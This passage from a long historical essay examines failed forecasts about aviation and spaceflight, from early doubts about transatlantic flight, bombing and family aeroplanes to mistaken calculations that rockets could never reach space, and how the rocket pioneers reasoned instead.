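Pickering's forecast about transatlantic flight was roughly right for about thirty years. John Alcock and Arthur Whitten Brown made the first non-stop Atlantic crossing by aeroplane in June 1919, with nobody else aboard. When Pan American Airways began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939, a one-way ticket cost $375, about half the price of a new car. Jets began flying the route in 1958, and the 747, with more than 300 seats, followed in 1970. Pickering erred by assuming that all later machines would cost as much as the first ones.

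His forecast of speed failed much sooner. He argued that because power grows as the cube of speed, aeroplanes had no hope of racing against locomotives or cars "with our present devices". But a faster aeroplane can use a smaller wing, as Chanute had pointed out in 1894. By 1920 the aeroplane speed record was well above any set on road or rail.

Orville Wright also doubted that aeroplanes would cross the Atlantic. In a statement that Aviation Quotations dates to about 1908, he said it was barely possible that a one-man machine could do it with a helpful wind, and that the chance would shrink rapidly for larger machines because they could not carry enough fuel. Alcock and Brown succeeded in a large twin-engined bomber with extra tanks. Orville had as much practical knowledge of aeroplanes as anyone alive, but the ones he knew had small engines and carried little fuel.

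### Hicks and the record book

Hicks's forecasts of October 1920 covered the next ten years, so they are unusually easy to check. He thought it would not be extravagant to expect 300 miles per hour by 1930. An aeroplane passed that speed in 1928, and the 1930 record was 357.7 miles per hour, according to Sunday Magazine.

He seems to have reasoned from the trend, but the 1920 figures don't show how to extend it. His figures put the rise in the record at about 137 miles per hour over ten years. Adding the same amount again gives 324 for 1930, which is close. Multiplying by the same factor again gives about 700, a speed no aeroplane reached until the late 1940s.

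Hicks also concluded that aircraft could cross from Europe in ten hours. That did not follow, because speed records were set by stripped racing machines flying for a few minutes with little fuel. Pan American's first passenger crossings took about a day, and regular flights of under ten hours began with jets, nearly thirty years after his date.

Hicks noted that builders were working on machines for a hundred men and suggested that aircraft might carry 250 by 1930. This was somewhat too high, and only one exceptional machine came near it. The Dornier Do X, a German flying boat of 1929, took 169 people on a short flight that October, a record at the time. Sunday Magazine calls the forecast a considerable underestimate, but it compares the weight of Hicks's 250 men, about 50,000 pounds, with the Do X's maximum take-off weight of 123,460 pounds, which includes the aircraft and its fuel.

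### Bombs from two miles up

Newcomb expected aircraft to have almost no use in war beyond reconnaissance. He dismissed the aeroplane as a weapon altogether. He wrote that airships were so vulnerable that one man with a repeating rifle could disable a whole fleet before the crews saw him. He thought they would have to stay two miles up, where they could do little except drop bombs on forts and warships, and that the bombs would nearly always miss.

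The arithmetic supports Newcomb's objection. He allowed thirty seconds for a bomb to fall two miles, close to the 26 or so it would take without air resistance. In thirty seconds, a warship steaming at 20 knots moves about a thousand feet. Chanute had made the same objection in 1894, comparing the bomber to someone shooting at a target from a fast train. Early displays made bombing look more accurate than it was. Scientific American's *Dropping Bombs from Flying Machines* pointed out that all such tests had been from 300 feet or less, a fall of about four seconds.

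Bombing from a height stayed inaccurate for decades. In August 1941 a British government study of photographs from night raids found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Newcomb was partly right about airships as well. They did a little damage in London before Allied aeroplanes defeated them, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, although this took incendiary bullets rather than a rifleman on the ground.

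His forecast failed because attackers found other targets and other methods. Bombers too inaccurate to hit a fort could still hit a city. Airminded's *Herr Martin's modest proposal* describes a 1908 *Daily Mail* editorial which judged that battleships would be safe from bombing but that great industrial centres could suffer a good deal of damage. Chanute had also warned that the "promiscuous dropping of explosives" would add to the horrors of battle.

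Pilots attacking ships learned to avoid dropping weapons from high up. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank two British capital ships, the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse*, mostly with torpedoes released close to the water. Newcomb's calculation was correct for attacks from high up, but he treated them as the only kind.

Even inventors of weapons disagreed about the military use of aircraft. *Airships in Warfare*, a newspaper report of a 1909 lecture by the American explosives expert Hudson Maxim, quotes him as calling the idea of wrecking London or Paris from a flying machine "the offspring of childish ignorance". He thought aircraft would need vast improvement before they could drop enough explosive. The Manawatu Herald's *Sir H. Maxim's Prophecy* (1909) reports that his brother Hiram, whose steam machine had torn up its rails in 1894, called the aeroplane a very efficient military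 weapon even in its present state. Hudson was right about the machines of 1909, but Hiram was closer on what they would become. If General Foch called aeroplanes toys, as he supposedly did, he was agreeing with Hudson.

The safest forecast was that aeroplanes would be used for scouting. Newcomb and Chanute both thought this possible, and in August and September 1914 airmen reported the German army's turn towards the Marne.

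### Air supremacy and the end of war

Hicks went to the other extreme and expected armies and navies to "cease either to be useful or necessary", because he thought an invincible air fleet could force its will on any country. The best evidence for his view is Japan, which surrendered in August 1945 without an invasion, after American bombers had burned most of its large cities and dropped two atomic bombs. But air power was decisive there only in combination with the forces Hicks thought it would replace. American marines and soldiers had first captured the islands the bombers flew from, and submarines had cut off much of Japan's shipping.

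Chanute drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same power to strike anywhere. He reasoned that no part of the field would be safe and that one chance explosive might kill the stronger side's commanders. With results so uncertain, governments would be less willing to go to war. Many Americans later shared this hope, which the historian Joseph Corn describes in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Winged Gospel*, an essay named after a 1920s phrase for the almost religious enthusiasm for aeroplanes. In 1915, with aircraft already killing civilians in Europe, the editor of *Flying* magazine called the conflict "the last great war in history" and expected aeroplanes to end national rivalries within a decade.

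The reasoning is defensible, and people still argue over whether nuclear weapons have deterred war roughly as Chanute described. But uncertainty can also persuade a government to strike before its enemy does. Hicks himself feared what would happen when "an unscrupulous nation" temporarily gained air supremacy. Chanute had no way to calculate how a frightened government would behave, as he could calculate an aeroplane's speed from its power and wings.

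### An aeroplane in every garage

Kaempffert doubted that an aeroplane would ever hold more than seven passengers, and he also pictured a thousand aeroplanes flying to the opera and landing in turn on the roof. These forecasts are consistent, because if aeroplanes had to stay small, a world in which everyone flew would need a great many of them. Dinwiddie expected very large machines that would serve more of the public than any craft for flying from home to office.

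The idea of a family aeroplane also rested on a comparison with the car. Corn explains that a flying car seemed the logical next step to Americans, who had seen electric streetcars, bicycles and the Model T Ford arrive within one lifetime. By 1945 the forecasts had become enormous.

Charles Coolidge Parlin, a market researcher, had more reason than most to be confident when he forecast the future of private aeroplanes in 1930, because he had accurately predicted the car industry's mergers and failures, according to Time. The Ashburton Guardian's *Future of Aviation* (1943) reported a forecast that William Burden, a US Department of Commerce official, made in October 1943. American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* records two more from 1945, and the American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945), a pamphlet for American soldiers, gives the range of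 guesses at the time.

| Forecast | Aeroplanes in the United States | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Parlin, 1930 | 250,000, then 1 million, privately owned | 1940, then 1945 |
| Burden, 1943 | 500,000 of all kinds | By 1953 |
| Civil Aeronautics Administration, 1945 | 400,000 to 2 million personal planes | About 1955 |
| *Saturday Evening Post*, 1945 | 3 to 15 million personal planes | After the war |
| Guesses in the soldiers' pamphlet, 1945 | 20,000 to about 450,000 private planes | Five to ten years after the war |

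During the war the country had only about 25,000 civil aircraft. Parlin could not have foreseen the war and had barely seen the start of the Depression, but those events can hardly explain a fortyfold error. The later forecasters briefly looked right in 1946, when Americans bought 33,254 personal planes, five times as many as in any earlier year, and Macy's department store in New York sold them on its fifth floor. Sales halved in 1947 and again in 1948. Around 1980 the personal fleet was still below 100,000, according to American Heritage. Only the soldiers' pamphlet had given a range wide enough to include the result.

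Cost explains much of the error. The pamphlet estimated that a $2,000 aeroplane cost about $1,000 a year to run for 100 hours of flying. Buying one and running it for seven years therefore cost $9,000, or nearly $13 per hour of flying. The same money would buy and run three or four good cars one after another. The pamphlet also noted that Americans had bought about 50,000 Cadillacs a year before the war at $2,000 each. That figure was much closer to aeroplane sales in 1946 than any of the survey forecasts were.

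In one survey 43.5 per cent of professional and business people expected to own an aeroplane, and in another as many as 85 per cent of Air Force pilots planned to. Both surveys recorded what people intended before they had to pay for an aeroplane or find somewhere to keep it.

In November 1933 Eugene Vidal, who ran the federal Bureau of Air Commerce, promised a metal aeroplane for $700, about as much as a medium-priced car. Time's *$700 Plane?* reported that a decent aeroplane then cost at least $2,000. Manufacturers objected that the metal alone would cost $360. Vidal was counting on mass production to lower the price, but mass production needed buyers first, and the government lawyers who controlled the funds refused to pay for private aeroplanes.

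The need for skill and the danger of flying were harder to remove. Henry Ford showed a single-seat "flying flivver" in 1926, but lost interest after one crashed in 1928 and killed its pilot. The engineer Fred Weick spent most of the 1930s designing the Ercoupe, a two-seater that would not spin and that a driver could steer with a wheel and no rudder pedals. Beginners loved it, but if a gust lifted one wing during landing, the pilot could not level the plane without also turning it, which could be fatal near the ground. Weick had given up part of the three-axis control that the Wrights worked out in 1902. Builders made only a little over 5,000 Ercoupes, according to WETA's *A Plane for Every Garage* (2016).

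An aeroplane also could not do most of what a family wanted from a car. According to the pamphlet, it could fly from St. Louis to Buffalo but could not take the children to school. Designers tried machines that could both drive and fly, and in 1936 a test pilot landed one in a Washington park and drove it to Vidal's office. On the road it cruised at 25 miles per hour. The gears, brakes and lights it needed for driving were useless weight in the air, and its light body and small wheels made it a poor car.

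The helicopter seemed to solve the problem of landing near home. In February 1951, *Popular Mechanics* showed a man pushing one into his suburban garage, but helicopters remained noisy, inefficient and relatively unsafe. Noise and crowding would also have worsened as more people owned them, since a neighbourhood can tolerate one helicopter more easily than one at every house.

The sociologist William Ogburn published *The Social Effects of Aviation* with two colleagues in 1946, the best year for aeroplane sales. *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight* calls him a voice of restraint because he studied what ordinary people thought and felt instead of relying on the industry's promoters. Even so, he expected aviation to slow population growth because families would put owning an aeroplane ahead of having children.

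The family aeroplane did succeed where its costs were easier to justify. In the sparsely populated states of Alaska, Nevada, Montana and Wyoming, where distances are long, many people fly their own planes to work or to the shops. American Heritage also describes Casa de Aero, a settlement of thirty-two families about forty miles from Chicago. Most of the breadwinners were airline pilots, and residents taxied from their own garages to a private airstrip and flew to work.

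## Why did scientists say that rockets could not reach space?

By 1920 aeroplanes had crossed the Atlantic, and hardly anyone still argued about whether people could fly. The debate was now about whether rockets could reach space. Over the next thirty years or so, newspaper writers, chemists, engineers and astronomers gave reasons why no rocket could leave the Earth, or at least why none could carry people to the Moon and back. Their reasons ranged from a mistake about elementary physics to real difficulties that engineers had to overcome.

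### Nothing to push against

Robert Goddard wanted to lift scientific instruments above the roughly 20 miles that balloons could reach. In a treatise for the Smithsonian Institution, he also calculated that a rocket made mostly of propellant could send a small mass clear of the Earth's gravity. To prove that a rocket had reached the Moon, he suggested sending flash powder to the dark face of the new Moon and watching for the flash through a telescope. The Smithsonian released the treatise in January 1920 with a press notice that mentioned the Moon, and newspapers across the country ran headlines about the moon rocket. Goddard had written nothing about carrying people, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, but more than a hundred volunteered to go.

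On 13 January the *New York Times* replied with an editorial called "A Severe Strain on Credulity". Its writer thought the rocket was a practical way to explore the upper air, but argued that once it left the atmosphere, further explosions could neither speed it up nor keep it going, because it would have only a vacuum to react against. The writer said Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". Gruntman's *Robert H. Goddard Story* reprints a further passage that accuses Jules Verne of the same error. Verne's travellers, stuck in orbit around the Moon, try to free themselves by firing rockets, which do produce thrust in a vacuum, contrary to the editorial's claim.

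Goddard had shown by experiment, years before the editorial appeared, that the outside air only hinders a rocket's jet. For the experiments in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (Goddard, 1919), he hung a steel chamber inside a pipe on top of a tank, pumped out the air, fired a charge of smokeless powder downwards and measured the recoil. The pressure ranged from about a hundredth of normal to a fifteen-hundredth. Gas bouncing off the bottom of the tank could push the chamber up, which would look like recoil. He therefore half filled one tank with wire fencing to break up the flow, and built another as a loop of pipe in which the gas could circulate and lose speed. He measured the effect of any rebound at less than one per cent. The gas generally left the chamber faster in the near-vacuum than in air, and the highest speed he considered reliable was 2.34 kilometres per second.

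These results were in the treatise that the editorial ridiculed. On 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon, the newspaper printed a correction saying that "further investigation and experimentation" had confirmed Newton's findings. Gruntman objects that this wording makes the matter sound unsettled in 1920, when it was already settled.

A Mr Morrell made more thoughtful criticisms in the London *Graphic* that November. He expected friction to keep the rocket red hot for most of the first hundred miles, and he doubted that anyone could hit a moving Moon. Goddard replied in *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921) that a rocket, unlike a shell, need not go fast where the air is thick. His rocket would stay below 2,000 feet per second for the first twenty miles and not reach 6.4 miles per second until it was more than 700 miles up. As for aim, astronomers knew the motions of the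 Earth and Moon well enough to predict eclipses years ahead, and small sideways thrusts could correct the rocket's course. A Soviet probe hit the Moon in September 1959.

### Too little energy in the fuel

Alexander Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Ernest Rutherford in New Zealand, offered a calculation in 1926. The British writer Arthur C. Clarke reprinted it in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Bickerton attacked the "foolish idea of shooting at the moon" in three steps:

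1. A projectile must travel at 7 miles per second to escape the Earth. At that speed each gram of it has energy equal to 15,180 calories of heat.
2. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew of, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram.
3. The explosive therefore has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, even with nothing to carry.

He concluded that the proposal was basically impossible. His argument seems to rule out every rocket that burns a chemical fuel, whatever its design.

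Bickerton's arithmetic is right, and even a better fuel would fall short. Hydrogen burning in oxygen releases roughly 3,200 calories per gram of the mixture, about a fifth of the energy required. His mistake is in the third step, where he assumed that the fuel has to escape Earth too. A rocket burns most of its fuel early and leaves the gas behind.

No single gram of fuel could lift itself out of Earth's gravity, but a rocket can burn many grams to lift one gram of something else. At an exhaust velocity of 4.4 kilometres per second, about the best that later hydrogen engines achieved in a vacuum, the rocket equation gives a little under 12 grams of propellant for each gram that escapes. This ignores losses to air and gravity on the way up. Each gram of propellant supplies about 2,300 calories of kinetic energy, for a total of about 27,000. The escaping gram takes 15,000 of those calories,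 and the exhaust gas carries off the rest.

Goddard had published the essential calculation seven years before Bickerton wrote, but the objection persisted. The English astronomer Richard Woolley repeated it in *Interplanetary Travel* (Woolley, 1936), a book review in the journal *Nature*. He wrote that the most powerful chemical reaction could not lift its own mass out of the Earth's gravitational field. But he admitted in the same sentence that a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, and then asked how much fuel it would need at the start.

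### Too much fuel to carry

Hans Lorenz, a professor of mechanics at Danzig, raised a much better objection in 1927 in the journal of the German engineers' association. He argued that no engineer could build a rocket with the mass ratio needed to escape the Earth using known fuels. Hermann Oberth, whose 1923 book had started the German enthusiasm for spaceflight, disagreed, and the two debated the question at an aeronautical meeting in Danzig in 1928.

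Whether a rocket can reach space depends mainly on its exhaust velocity. The table applies the rocket equation to four journeys, ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the climb. A return trip to the Moon requires speed changes of 11.2 kilometres per second to leave the Earth, 2.4 to land on the Moon, 2.4 to leave it and 11.2 to stop at the Earth, or about 27 in all. If the Earth's air does the final braking, the total falls to 16.

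| Journey | Change of speed | Mass ratio at 2 km/s exhaust | Mass ratio at 4.4 km/s exhaust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | 8 km/s | 55 | 6 |
| Escape from the Earth | 11.2 km/s | 270 | 13 |
| Moon and back, braked at the Earth by air | 16 km/s | 3,000 | 38 |
| Moon and back, braked by rocket throughout | 27.2 km/s | 800,000 | 480 |

The two right-hand columns differ so much because the exhaust velocity is in the exponent. Goddard explained that multiplying the exhaust velocity by five reduces the starting mass to its fifth root. He estimated that one of his own rockets would need a starting mass of at least 9.8 pounds to lift one pound to 232 miles. For a rocket like the signal rockets that ships then carried, the starting mass in pounds would be roughly 9.8 raised to the 27th power, which is far more than the mass of the Earth.

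Forecasters who agreed on the rocket equation could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they assumed different exhaust velocities. Oberth expected about 1.6 kilometres per second from alcohol and oxygen, and about 4 from hydrogen and oxygen. Escaping Earth requires a mass ratio of about 1,100 at the lower speed and 16 at the higher one. Even Walter Hohmann, a German engineer and spaceflight enthusiast, had once taken 2 kilometres per second as the highest attainable exhaust velocity, as he recalled in *The Attainability of Heavenly Bodies* (1925). He later realised that much higher speeds were possible.

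Nobody had run a hydrogen rocket engine by 1927, and no hydrogen-fuelled stage flew successfully until 1963, so Lorenz had good reason to doubt that anyone would build such a rocket soon. His claim that the ratio was hopeless was less justified, because textbooks already listed the energy released by burning hydrogen.

Some sceptics would have been wrong even if rocket fuels had never improved. In October 1938 Orson Welles's radio play about an invasion from Mars frightened many American listeners. Science Service, an American agency that supplied science news to the press, tried to calm them by saying that such a journey was impossible. According to Carter's *Rockets to the Moon*, it claimed that a rocket could not carry enough fuel to escape even the weaker gravity of Mars. Escaping Mars takes a speed of about 5 kilometres per second. At an exhaust velocity of only 2 kilometres per second,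 a rocket needs a mass ratio (its fuelled mass divided by its empty mass) of about 12, which two stages can supply with a ratio of 3.5 each.

### A million tons for one pound

In 1941 John W. Campbell, a mathematician at the University of Alberta (not the science-fiction editor of the same name), published the most elaborate calculation arguing against spaceflight. In "Rocket Flight to the Moon", which appeared in the *Philosophical Magazine*, he concluded that a rocket would have to weigh about a million tons at take-off for every pound it brought back from the Moon.

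That is a ratio of about two billion, roughly 2,500 times the highest figure in the table. Part of the gap is justified, because a mass ratio includes empty tanks and engines in the mass that arrives, while Campbell counted only the cargo.

Staging shows how much this matters. Suppose each stage has a mass ratio of 5, counting everything above it as cargo, and suppose a tenth of each stage's own weight is tank and engine. The stage must then weigh eight times as much as its cargo, so every added stage multiplies the total weight by nine. For the return trip braked by rocket throughout:

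- at an exhaust velocity of 2 kilometres per second, the rocket needs nine stages and weighs about 390 million pounds for each pound of cargo, or roughly 170,000 tons;
- at 4.4 kilometres per second, it needs four stages and weighs about 6,600 pounds for each pound of cargo, or roughly 3 tons.

Campbell's answer is only about six times worse than the first of these, so a slow exhaust alone is nearly enough to produce a figure like his. Clarke, who thought Campbell's mathematics faultless, blamed two other assumptions. Campbell had chosen a path that wasted a great deal of energy, and he had let the rocket accelerate so slowly that it burned most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. Clarke compared this to working out a car's performance with the brakes on. If an engine's thrust is only a tenth greater than the rocket's weight, ten of every eleven pounds of thrust only hold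 the rocket up.

Apollo 11 weighed about 6.5 million pounds at launch and brought back a capsule of about 11,000 pounds, or roughly 600 pounds at launch for each pound returned. Hydrogen fuel in the upper stages helped reduce the launch weight, but much of the saving came from the flight plan. Most of the ship stayed in orbit around the Moon while two of the crew landed. The crew also discarded each part once they had finished with it, and used the Earth's atmosphere to slow down on their return. Campbell's equation accounted for none of these choices, so he had shown only that one way of going to the Moon was absurd.

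After the war many people still believed that chemical fuels were too weak. Time's *Interplanetary Travel* quoted a calculation that a 100-ton spaceship would need nearly 8,000 tons of petrol and liquid oxygen to leave the Earth. That is a mass ratio of about 80, which corresponds to a reasonable exhaust velocity of 2.5 kilometres per second. According to the article, pre-war fuels were barely sufficient even in theory, and atomic energy had changed everything.

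The Cambridge mathematician Fred Hoyle wrote in *Exploring the Solar System*, an article that newspapers carried in 1950, that existing rockets had an exhaust speed of a little over one mile per second. He thought hotter engines might reach two miles per second, but that practical space travel needed an exhaust speed of about ten. He expected builders to reach that speed by heating hydrogen with a nuclear reactor, and wrote that only an optimist would believe in a safe return trip to the Moon within a hundred years.

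Apollo 11 made that trip less than nineteen years later, and its fastest exhaust was about 2.6 miles per second. With Hoyle's exhaust speed of ten miles per second, the whole journey would need a mass ratio of only about 5, even with rocket braking throughout. An engineer could nearly achieve that without staging, which Hoyle's article does not mention. He was right that people would reach the Moon one day, but his date was wrong because, like Newcomb, he thought a new source of power was needed when a better arrangement of the existing ones was enough.

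### Would the pilot survive?

T. O'Conor Sloane, who edited the American magazine *Amazing Stories* in the early 1930s, published many tales of interplanetary travel but did not believe the journeys in them were possible. According to Carter, he thought the acceleration needed to reach escape velocity would crush the pilot.

Sloane's objection is correct for a gun. Verne's travellers would have felt about 23,000 times their normal weight as they accelerated to escape velocity, 11.2 kilometres per second, inside a 900-foot cannon. A rocket can gain the same speed over several minutes. If it accelerates upwards at three times the acceleration of gravity, it reaches escape velocity in a little over six minutes, and its passengers feel four times their normal weight.

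Nobody in 1930 knew for certain that a person could bear this for so long. In 1924 the American army pilot James Doolittle had withstood more than seven times his weight while pulling out of dives, but for much less than six minutes. A gentler climb would be easier on the crew but would use more fuel against gravity, so the limits of the human body also affected the mass ratio. Science-fiction writers strapped their heroes into padded seats and let them faint, or invented "acceleration compensators". Carter considers the question unresolved until the test flights and centrifuge experiments of the late 1950s. Apollo crews felt at most about four times their weight during ascent.

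Sloane treated a real gap in knowledge as if it settled the question. The forces were no greater than those pilots had already survived, but only an experiment could show how long a person could stand them.

Hoyle also warned in 1950 that small solid particles in space might strike a ship at more than 40 miles per second, with far more penetrating power than any anti-tank bullet. The hazard is real, and designers still shield spacecraft against it. But particles large enough to wreck a ship turned out to be rare, and no Apollo crew encountered one.

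### Woolley's review and the comparison with the aeroplane

Woolley's 1936 review was of *Rockets through Space*, by P. E. Cleator, who had founded the British Interplanetary Society in 1933. Cleator reminded his readers that experts had once called heavier-than-air flight impossible. Other enthusiasts made the same comparison. Hugo Gernsback, Sloane's predecessor at *Amazing Stories*, wrote in 1927 that the same class of reputable scientists who had laughed at the aeroplane were now laughing at spaceflight.

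Woolley replied that such an analogy "may be misleading", and he was right that it proves very little, because Newcomb's mistake about aeroplanes is no evidence about the energy in a gram of fuel. The difference between the two cases also favours the sceptics, since a forecaster in 1936 could not expect fuels to keep improving as engines had. Engine weight per horsepower fell from 60 pounds to 4 in less than twenty years and went on falling, whereas chemistry limits exhaust velocity, and hydrogen and oxygen already come close to that limit.

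Woolley made the same error of method as Newcomb, treating the requirements of one design as a limit on all designs. He pictured a rocket of twenty million tons sending twenty tons to Venus and back, a ratio of a million. Landing on Venus and returning, with rockets doing all the braking, requires a total velocity change of about 44 kilometres per second. At an exhaust velocity of just over 3 kilometres per second, which petrol and oxygen can give, the ratio does come to about a million.

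So Woolley's figure was fair for Venus, where nobody has yet landed and returned. But Cleator had called a trip to the Moon already possible, and Venus is a far harder destination. Woolley also asked how a small party could assemble a two-million-ton return rocket on the surface. He had just said that the original twenty million tons covered the journey there and back, in which case the travellers would have brought their return rocket with them.

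Woolley's objection to landing was shrewder. He wrote that a rocket would have no fuel to spare for braking, that a parachute would not work on the airless Moon, and that one opened on return to the Earth might burn up like a meteor. He was correct about the parachute. Hohmann had considered heating during landing in 1925, but engineers had no reliable answer until the 1950s, when they gave returning capsules a blunt face and a coating that burned away slowly. Woolley came close to this solution when he noted that the heat might only pit a thick-walled rocket, though it would ruin a light parachute. A capsule's thick wall can take the heat first, and its parachutes can open once it has slowed down, as they did on Apollo 11.

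Woolley's conclusion was also milder than the usual quotation suggests. He dismissed the scheme as "essentially unpractical", but he wrote of "present conditions" and granted that safely released sub-atomic energy would change the position. daviddarling.info's *Cleator, P(hilip) E(llaby) (1908–1994)* misquotes "unpractical" as "impracticable" and, more seriously, adds a bracketed explanation that makes the rejected idea "shooting rockets into space". Woolley was rejecting interplanetary travel. Later in the same review, he proposed shooting a rocket a hundred miles up to photograph the Sun's ultraviolet light, which the atmosphere blocks. American scientists began doing almost exactly that in October 1946, with a captured V-2.

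Other astronomers were less careful. Carter records that William Pickering, the Harvard astronomer who had doubted that aeroplanes would carry passengers across the Atlantic, told an American magazine in 1927 that the only feasible way to reach the Moon was through the eyepiece of a telescope. By the early 1950s the doubts had narrowed. Time reported that the British astronomer J. G. Porter accepted the general idea of space travel as "sound enough" but thought that engineers had overlooked some basic difficulties. Those engineers estimated that a trip to the Moon would cost $4 billion. Apollo cost about $25 billion, so there was good reason to doubt at least their cost estimate.

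Woolley's most famous remark came in January 1956, when he arrived in London to become Astronomer Royal and told reporters that space travel was "utter bilge". Collections of bad predictions usually leave out the rest of his answer. According to Time magazine, he said he did not think anybody would put up enough money, asked what good it would do, and said that astronomers would learn more if they spent the same sum on instruments. Twenty years earlier he had argued from fuel and mass, but now he was predicting how useful space travel would be and whether governments would pay for it. Sputnik went up twenty-one months later, and rivalry with the Soviet Union soon persuaded the United States to spend the money. He may still have been right that astronomers would have learned more from spending it on instruments.

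### The rocket that Cherwell did not believe in

Cleator had complained that the British Air Ministry took no interest in rockets. Woolley answered that everyone ought to be thankful, provided that other countries' ministries were equally indifferent. But the German Army had already recruited the young engineer Wernher von Braun for secret rocket work in 1932.

By the spring of 1943, British intelligence had enough reports of a long-range German rocket for the government to order an investigation. In June, photographs of the research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, showed objects about forty feet long. Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Winston Churchill's closest scientific adviser, suspected a hoax. R. V. Jones, a physicist in air intelligence and Cherwell's former student, argued against him in front of Churchill on 29 June. Jones later described the dispute in his memoir *Most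 Secret War* (1978).

Cherwell's doubts rested on the assumption that a German rocket would burn solid fuel. The experts he trusted, notably Alwyn Crow, who ran Britain's rocket programme, built rockets that burned cordite, a solid explosive similar to Goddard's smokeless powder, and they assumed the Germans would use something like it. A solid fuel burns inside its own container, so the whole casing has to withstand the pressure of the burning gas. A casing strong enough for a rocket of that size would be extremely heavy, and lifting it would take still more fuel. On this reasoning, a rocket able to reach London from the Continent might weigh sixty tons or more. Cherwell thought it absurd that the Germans would build one, let alone launch it from a site that bombers could find.

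In a liquid-fuel rocket, only the small combustion chamber and its plumbing have to withstand high pressure, so the tanks can be thin. The V-2, which burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, weighed about 13 tons fuelled and about 4 tons empty, including a one-ton warhead, so its mass ratio was a little over 3. Its exhaust velocity was only about 2 kilometres per second, no better than Goddard had measured with powder in 1916. The experts were therefore roughly right about the energy of the fuel but overestimated the weight of the container it needed.

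The sceptics could have known about the advantages of liquid fuel. *Willy Ley* (Buss, 2017) describes how the German rocket society spent the late 1920s explaining them to anyone who would listen. When the car maker Fritz von Opel publicly ran a car driven by powder rockets in 1928, Ley, a leading member of the society, was furious that the publicity went to what he considered almost the least efficient kind of rocket. In Britain, the engineer Isaac Lubbock had been developing a motor that burned petrol and liquid oxygen. He told the investigators in the autumn of 1943 that a liquid-fuelled rocket of the reported size was feasible, but Cherwell remained doubtful.

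The first V-2s hit London on 8 September 1944, and the weapon killed about 2,700 people in Britain. Cherwell had suggested that the rocket might be a distraction from a pilotless aircraft, and the Germans did have one, the V-1, which reached London in June. He was also right that a long-range rocket would be a poor use of German resources, because each V-2 was expensive, delivered about a ton of explosive and could not be used again. But he let his belief that the rocket made little sense for Germany influence his judgement of whether Germany could build it.

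Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, knew what the V-2 could do when he testified to a Senate committee in December 1945. He said that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years, and he wished Americans would leave it out of their thinking. Short versions of the quotation often omit that he meant a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb from one continent to another and hit a chosen city accurately. In 1945 nobody knew how to build such a rocket, and atomic bombs weighed more than four tons, several times the V-2's load.

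Bush was forecasting a date, but "many years" is too vague to score precisely. Part of the difficulty he saw disappeared because the hydrogen bomb, first tested in 1952, was so destructive that a missile no longer had to land close to its target. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew a missile with intercontinental range. Six weeks later a rocket of the same type put Sputnik into orbit.

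## How did the rocket pioneers reason, and how good were their dates?

The critics who ruled out spaceflight and its founders used the same rocket equation. Three of the founders worked through it largely alone: the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Kaluga, Robert Goddard in Massachusetts, and Hermann Oberth in Transylvania. Oberth added a comparison with Goddard's results to his 1923 book, and *Oberth's Appreciation of Goddard's Rocket Inventions* takes this comparison as evidence that the two men reached their results independently. Woolley and Campbell had asked how heavy one particular ship would be, whereas the founders looked for a fuel and an arrangement that would make a ship light enough.

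### From the equation to a design

Tsiolkovsky (1903), in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, began by ruling out the alternatives. A balloon able to lift one kilogram of instruments to 27 kilometres would need a skin five times lighter than cigarette paper, unless it was gigantic. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower could throw a shell 300 kilometres up, but everything inside would weigh about a thousand times as much as usual while the shell was in the barrel. A rocket can gain speed gradually, so he chose the rocket and went on in four steps:

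1. He picked liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, because he knew of no other reaction that gave so much heat for each kilogram burned.
2. He supposed that all the heat became motion, which gives an exhaust velocity of 5.7 kilometres per second. With this fuel, no engine could do better.
3. He put that figure into the rocket equation. Fuel weighing three times as much as the empty rocket would bring it almost to orbital speed, and six times as much would almost free it from the Earth.
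4. He subtracted the loss to gravity. If the thrust is ten times the rocket's weight, a vertical climb costs a tenth of the speed, and a slanting climb costs less.

The method is sound, but the exhaust speed in the second step is an upper limit that no engine reaches. At the 4.4 kilometres per second of later hydrogen engines, a rocket needs nearly twice as much fuel to escape as Tsiolkovsky calculated. He admitted that his figure was somewhat too high. He also hoped that chemists would find lighter elements that released far more energy, but they never did. He did not use staging in 1903, so his design depended on an exhaust speed that nobody could produce. He wrote that the problem needed "a thousand times more work" than he had given it.

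Goddard started from the exhaust velocity he had measured, nearly 8,000 feet per second. The smooth, tapered nozzle on his steel chamber converted up to 64 per cent of the powder's energy into motion, against 2 per cent in an ordinary rocket. He calculated with 7,000 feet (2.1 kilometres) per second to allow for the weight of empty casing that the rocket would shed. At that speed, the rocket had to weigh 602 pounds at launch for each pound that escaped the Earth. The rocket equation alone gives about 190 pounds, so gravity and air resistance roughly tripled the weight. With half the exhaust velocity, the rocket would have had to weigh 351,000 pounds, even starting from a height of 15,000 feet.

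He sized his Moon rocket in the same way. On a fairly clear night he could see the flash from 0.0029 grams of powder at a distance of 2.24 miles. The Moon is about 98,000 times as far away, and the light reaching an observer falls with the square of the distance. But a one-foot telescope gathers more than 20,000 times as much light as the eye, so he calculated that 2.67 pounds of powder on the Moon would make a flash just visible through one. After allowing for a brighter flash, its container and the last small rocket, he put the starting weight at 8 to 10 tons.

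Goddard's calculations were better than the rocket he tried to build. He planned to feed cartridges of powder into a small chamber, as in a machine gun, so that most of the rocket could be propellant. By November 1918 he had a device that flew straight but fired only a few cartridges, and no cartridge rocket has ever reached space. He turned to liquid fuels in 1920. He had already noted in the treatise that hydrogen and oxygen would reduce the starting weight to between 43.5 and 119 pounds for each pound that escaped, again assuming a launch from 15,000 feet.

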